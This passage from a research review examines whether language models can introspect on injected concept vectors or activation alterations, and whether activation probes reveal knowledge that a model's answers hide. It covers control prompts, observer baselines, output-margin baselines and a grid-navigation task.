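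Lederman and Mahowald then had the model read a transcript in which a researcher tells another model about injected thoughts, and asked it whether the other model had received one. The transcript doesn't reveal the answer. Meanwhile, they injected a concept into the model reading the transcript.

At many layers, the models reported an injection in the other model about as often as in themselves. Injection seems to make "yes" answers to this kind of question more likely, so the models' reports about themselves at those layers are poor evidence of introspection. Unrelated questions had mostly failed to reveal this bias. A control question should therefore closely resemble the original.

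At some early layers, the models claimed injections in themselves much more often than in another model. Lederman and Mahowald first took this gap as evidence of direct access to the model's own state, but later lost confidence in that reading. The prompt about the other model was much longer, and when they wrote equally long prompts about the model itself, the rate of claims at early layers also fell. With a short prompt about another model, called "Chat", Qwen made many more claims about the other model, though often still fewer than about itself. The remaining gap is therefore smaller and depends on the prompt's wording.

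Lederman and Mahowald also tested other false claims at the layers where the gap was largest. At one setting, 29% of Qwen's coherent replies included the claim that it could feel hands, and 16.3% included the claim that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Claims to detect injected thoughts were more frequent than either of these at the same layers, so this control doesn't account for all of Qwen's detection either.

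The evidence that the models can name the concept is weaker. Qwen named the wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those answers (75%) were "apple". Without any injection, Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97% when the prompt is "Name a word", so it seems to have guessed from a strong prior. It named the right concept in at most 13.9% of coherent replies at any layer, even though the judge model's instructions allowed loosely related words.

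Even a correct name may not come from introspection. The vector pushes the model towards talking about the concept, so the name may emerge as the reply goes on. The timing at one layer fits this explanation, since wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words and right ones after about 43. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen still claimed detection about as often, but at the later layers it mentioned the concept much less.

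In a copied version of the task, the concept word replaced the model's "Ok" early in the conversation. This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming at one layer from 6.1% to 23.8%, while its detection rate rose by at most 11.4 percentage points at any layer. Without an injection, neither model claimed to detect one, even when the concept word was in the conversation. A model can therefore copy the name from the text, but the word's presence alone doesn't explain why the model claims to detect an injection.

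### An injected thought or a manipulated prompt

In Lindsey's main design, "my activations were altered" and "my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated the two claims with a "gaslight" condition, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and related everything to that concept. This makes the model's state unusual without adding anything to its activations.

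At first, the models could choose only between an injection and no injection. Like Claude, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B rarely reported an injection on ordinary trials and correctly reported some of the real ones. But both often reported an injection in the gaslight condition.

The researchers then added manipulation of the text as a third option. Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often. Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's pattern with two options but failed with three. These self-reports therefore don't show that the models can recognize an injection specifically, because a general sensitivity to anything unusual would explain them.

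This test is not fully decisive, because a model that can report only an injection or nothing has no accurate way to report an unusual preoccupation with sushi, even if it correctly senses one. Singh and colleagues accept that a model could monitor its state without knowing what caused it.

The third option has a different problem, because a model could identify the manipulation in the gaslight condition by reading the prompt, without introspection. A model that misses it has failed a task close to a copied item. It may have failed partly because it misunderstood the options, and the evaluator should check this with a version that asks only whether the prompt contains such an instruction.

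### The strongest reader of the output

An altered model may also write strange text and then infer from it that something is wrong. To rule this out, Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, compares the model's report with those of observers who see its visible output but not its activations. The paper proposes three observers: an unaltered copy of the model, a stronger model, and a classifier trained on other outputs. The model's report has to do better than all three of theirs.

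The model should be compared with the best observer because a weak one can miss clues in the text. In an invented example, a model's reports of whether it was altered are correct in 70% of trials, while the three observers score 60% (a copy of the model), 68% and 72% (a classifier). The model's ten-point lead over its copy doesn't show that it has private information, because the classifier reached 72% from the output alone.

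Ferrara altered the activations of eight open models, with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, while they worked on ordinary benchmark questions. He then asked each model whether its computation had changed. Sham trials used the same procedure without the alteration. He also used random alterations as a control. These are most informative if they disturb the output as much as the main alterations, but the two matched closely in only one model.

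No model reliably distinguished altered from sham trials. In the largest set of tests, with 11,216 pairs, the AUROC was 50.07%, and Ferrara calculates that the true advantage over chance is below 0.15 percentage points.

The activations of two models contained a trace of the alteration, since probes distinguished altered from sham trials with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. Ferrara also trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to report such alterations. It was correct on all 100 altered and all 100 sham trials, even though the alterations tested were not in its training data. The procedure can therefore detect a model that reports changes correctly.

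The observers contributed little to this result. Only the weakest, the unaltered copy, was used in the main tests, where the question came before the model had written an answer, so the copy could read only the task. A pilot with the trained classifier had 13 held-out cases, too few to be useful. Ferrara points out that a report that can't beat chance wouldn't beat a stronger observer either. But if a model had succeeded, he would have needed all three observers to interpret the result.

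The tight bound also depends on only two models. Of the 11,216 pairs, 7,570 came from Qwen2.5-7B, which answered that nothing had changed on almost every trial. A model that always gives the same answer has an AUROC of exactly 50%, however many trials it completes. The narrow interval therefore shows that Qwen rarely reports changes when asked this way, but it is weaker evidence about whether Qwen could. Qwen's stated confidence was lower on altered trials, giving an AUROC of 64.7%, but that may be a response to disruption in general.

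Ferrara's result doesn't contradict Lindsey's. Ferrara tested smaller models, and his alterations didn't correspond to a concept the model could name. When Lindsey injected random vectors, Claude claimed to notice them in only 9 of 100 trials, even at a greater strength.

### How much a failed control should count

Ferrara concludes that the open models he tested can't introspect on this kind of change. Singh and colleagues say the evidence doesn't establish introspection, but they explicitly don't conclude that the models lack it. Lederman and Mahowald think large open models can introspect, though usually without identifying what they have detected.

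Singh and colleagues partly disagree with Lederman and Mahowald about what introspection is. Singh and colleagues describe a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Its reports could be accurate and depend directly on the internal state, but they wouldn't call this introspection in the strong sense, which requires the system to represent its state as a state. Lederman and Mahowald count detecting an anomaly as introspection. A control that compares reports with the text can show that a report carries private information, but it can't settle which definition to use.

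They also disagree about what follows when a control fails. An evaluator might start with even odds that a model has internal access, and expect a certain pattern of reports with a probability of 80% if it does and 10% if it doesn't. Observing the pattern multiplies the odds by 8. If a control then reveals a bias that would produce the same pattern 80% of the time without access, the likelihood ratio becomes 0.8/0.8, or 1, and the odds return to even. The failed control removes the evidence for access without providing evidence against it.

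To lower the odds below even, the evaluator needs a test that a model with access would be likelier to pass. Suppose such a model would pass the three-option test 30% of the time, because it may sense its state without knowing the cause, and a model without access would pass 10% of the time. A failure then multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.9, or 0.78, which is weak evidence. If a model with access would pass 95% of the time, a failure would multiply them by 0.05/0.9, or about 0.06. (All these figures are invented.)

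Nobody knows how often a model with access would pass. Ferrara's trained copy passed every time, but he had trained it for this task. A model without that training might have some access and still not connect it with the question.

Lederman and Mahowald found a sign of this in the middle layers. When the models denied an injection that had taken place, those layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than they did without an injection, and later layers reversed this. A denial is therefore weak evidence that the injection left no signal. The injection made "yes" less likely on unrelated questions, which suggests that it didn't create a general bias towards "yes", but a bias specific to questions about injected thoughts could still explain the shift in the middle layers.

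### Knowledge that a probe finds and the answer hides

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found a more extreme mismatch between a model's activations and its answers. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid, and asked whether each followed from its premises. The model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. But a probe on its activations ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 96.4% when tested on types of argument the probe hadn't been trained on.

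Villuri and colleagues checked the model's output probabilities before crediting the probe with finding hidden knowledge. The margin, which is the model's score for "YES" minus its score for "NO", was above zero for all 1,200 conclusions, so the model always said "YES". But the margin was usually higher for valid conclusions, and it alone separated valid from invalid ones with an AUROC of 88.7%. When they moved the cutoff from zero to a value chosen on other types of argument, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%.

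Most of the knowledge that seemed hidden was available without looking at the activations. The probe beat the margin by 7.6 points for this model and by about one point for versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

Some of the probe's success didn't depend on the logic, since a probe still had an AUROC of 81.7% with the premises removed. Many of the invalid conclusions were negated sentences, which may sound less plausible on their own. Villuri and colleagues needed a task in which the proposed answer alone gives no clue to whether it is correct.

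### The ant on a grid

In this task, an ant starts at the centre of a grid and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two units up. The model reads the moves and a candidate endpoint, and says whether the ant ends there. The endpoint is derived, because the model has to add up the moves. Every wrong endpoint is the right one for another path with the same number of moves, as in this simplified example:

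| Moves | Right endpoint | Wrong endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 3 left, 2 up | (−3, 2) | (1, −1) |
| 1 right, 1 down | (1, −1) | (2, 4) |
| 2 right, 4 up | (2, 4) | (−3, 2) |

Each position appears once as a right answer and once as a wrong one, so knowing the candidate alone does not help predict whether it is right. A probe given only the candidate scored 0.500, exactly chance.

Qwen3-0.6B again answered "YES" to everything. The table gives the AUROC of its margin and of a probe on its activations.

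| Paths | Candidate only | Margin | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long (4–6 moves) | 50.0% | 53.8% | 58.1% |
| Short (2–3 moves) | 50.0% | 58.7% | 70.4% |

On the short paths, the probe outperformed the margin by nearly 12 points, so the activations contained information that the output probabilities only partly reflected and that the candidate can't have supplied. On the long paths, both measures were close to chance, and Villuri and colleagues conclude that there was essentially nothing for the probe to find.

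That conclusion is slightly too strong. With 1,600 independent trials, half of them with the right endpoint, a useless probe's AUROC would typically vary by about 1.4 points from 50%. A score of 58.1% therefore suggests a weak signal, although trials that share a path or an endpoint aren't fully independent. The probe could also miss information in another form, because it looks only for a linear pattern at one position in one layer.

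The candidate-only control can't reveal a shortcut that needs both the moves and the candidate, which is the limit Feng and colleagues identified. In the first row of the example, the ant never moves right, so an endpoint to the right of the centre, such as (1, −1), must be wrong. The model could reject it by comparing directions, without adding up the moves. The same is true of the other two rows, so some of the 70.4% could come from such comparisons. An evaluator could take each wrong endpoint from a path that uses the same directions, so that only the distances differ.

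In a 1.7-billion-parameter version of the model, the margin was again more informative than the answers. The answers were 52.5% accurate, but the margin had an AUROC of 79.9%, and moving the cutoff raised accuracy to 70.9%.

### Ten features of the visible answer

Studies of probes usually let the model write its own answer and then test whether a probe can predict if that answer is correct. The visible answer now varies in length, format and completeness, and all of these may go along with being right. Villuri and colleagues measured ten such features of the answers to their logic problems and used them as a baseline. These are the AUROCs for predicting correctness on problems unlike those in the training data:

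| How the answers were marked | Ten visible features | Probe on activations |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 87.0% | 85.6% |
| Two judge models, strict (4-billion-parameter model) | 94.7% | 81.8% |
| Two judge models, lenient (same model) | 97.0% | 83.7% |

The ten features matched the probe in the first row and beat it by 13 points in the other two. Adding the activations to the features didn't improve the predictions. These small models often failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, so a reader could spot many wrong answers without following the logic.

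Some of the probe's apparent success came from the marking. The keyword rule counted an answer as correct if it shared enough words with the expected answer, and that overlap depends partly on the answer's length and wording. A probe that tracked length and wording would therefore predict the label well. Under the judges' strict marking, the share of correct answers fell from 15.7% to 5.5%.

A probe applied before the model starts to write can still use information from the question, though not from the written answer. At that point, four measures of the problem's difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted success better than any probe. The probe may have learned which problems are hard, as in Seo and colleagues' example of a model that is weak at history.

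Villuri and colleagues' baseline shows that when a model writes its own answers, this design can't distinguish a probe that detects the model's judgement from one that detects the form of the answer. They don't conclude that the activations contain no information about that judgement. If a stronger model wrote complete but wrong answers, length and format would reveal less about which answers were correct, so an evaluator should recalculate the baseline for each model. The evaluator can also restrict the answer to "YES" or "NO", as in the ant task, and report the margin alongside the probe's results.
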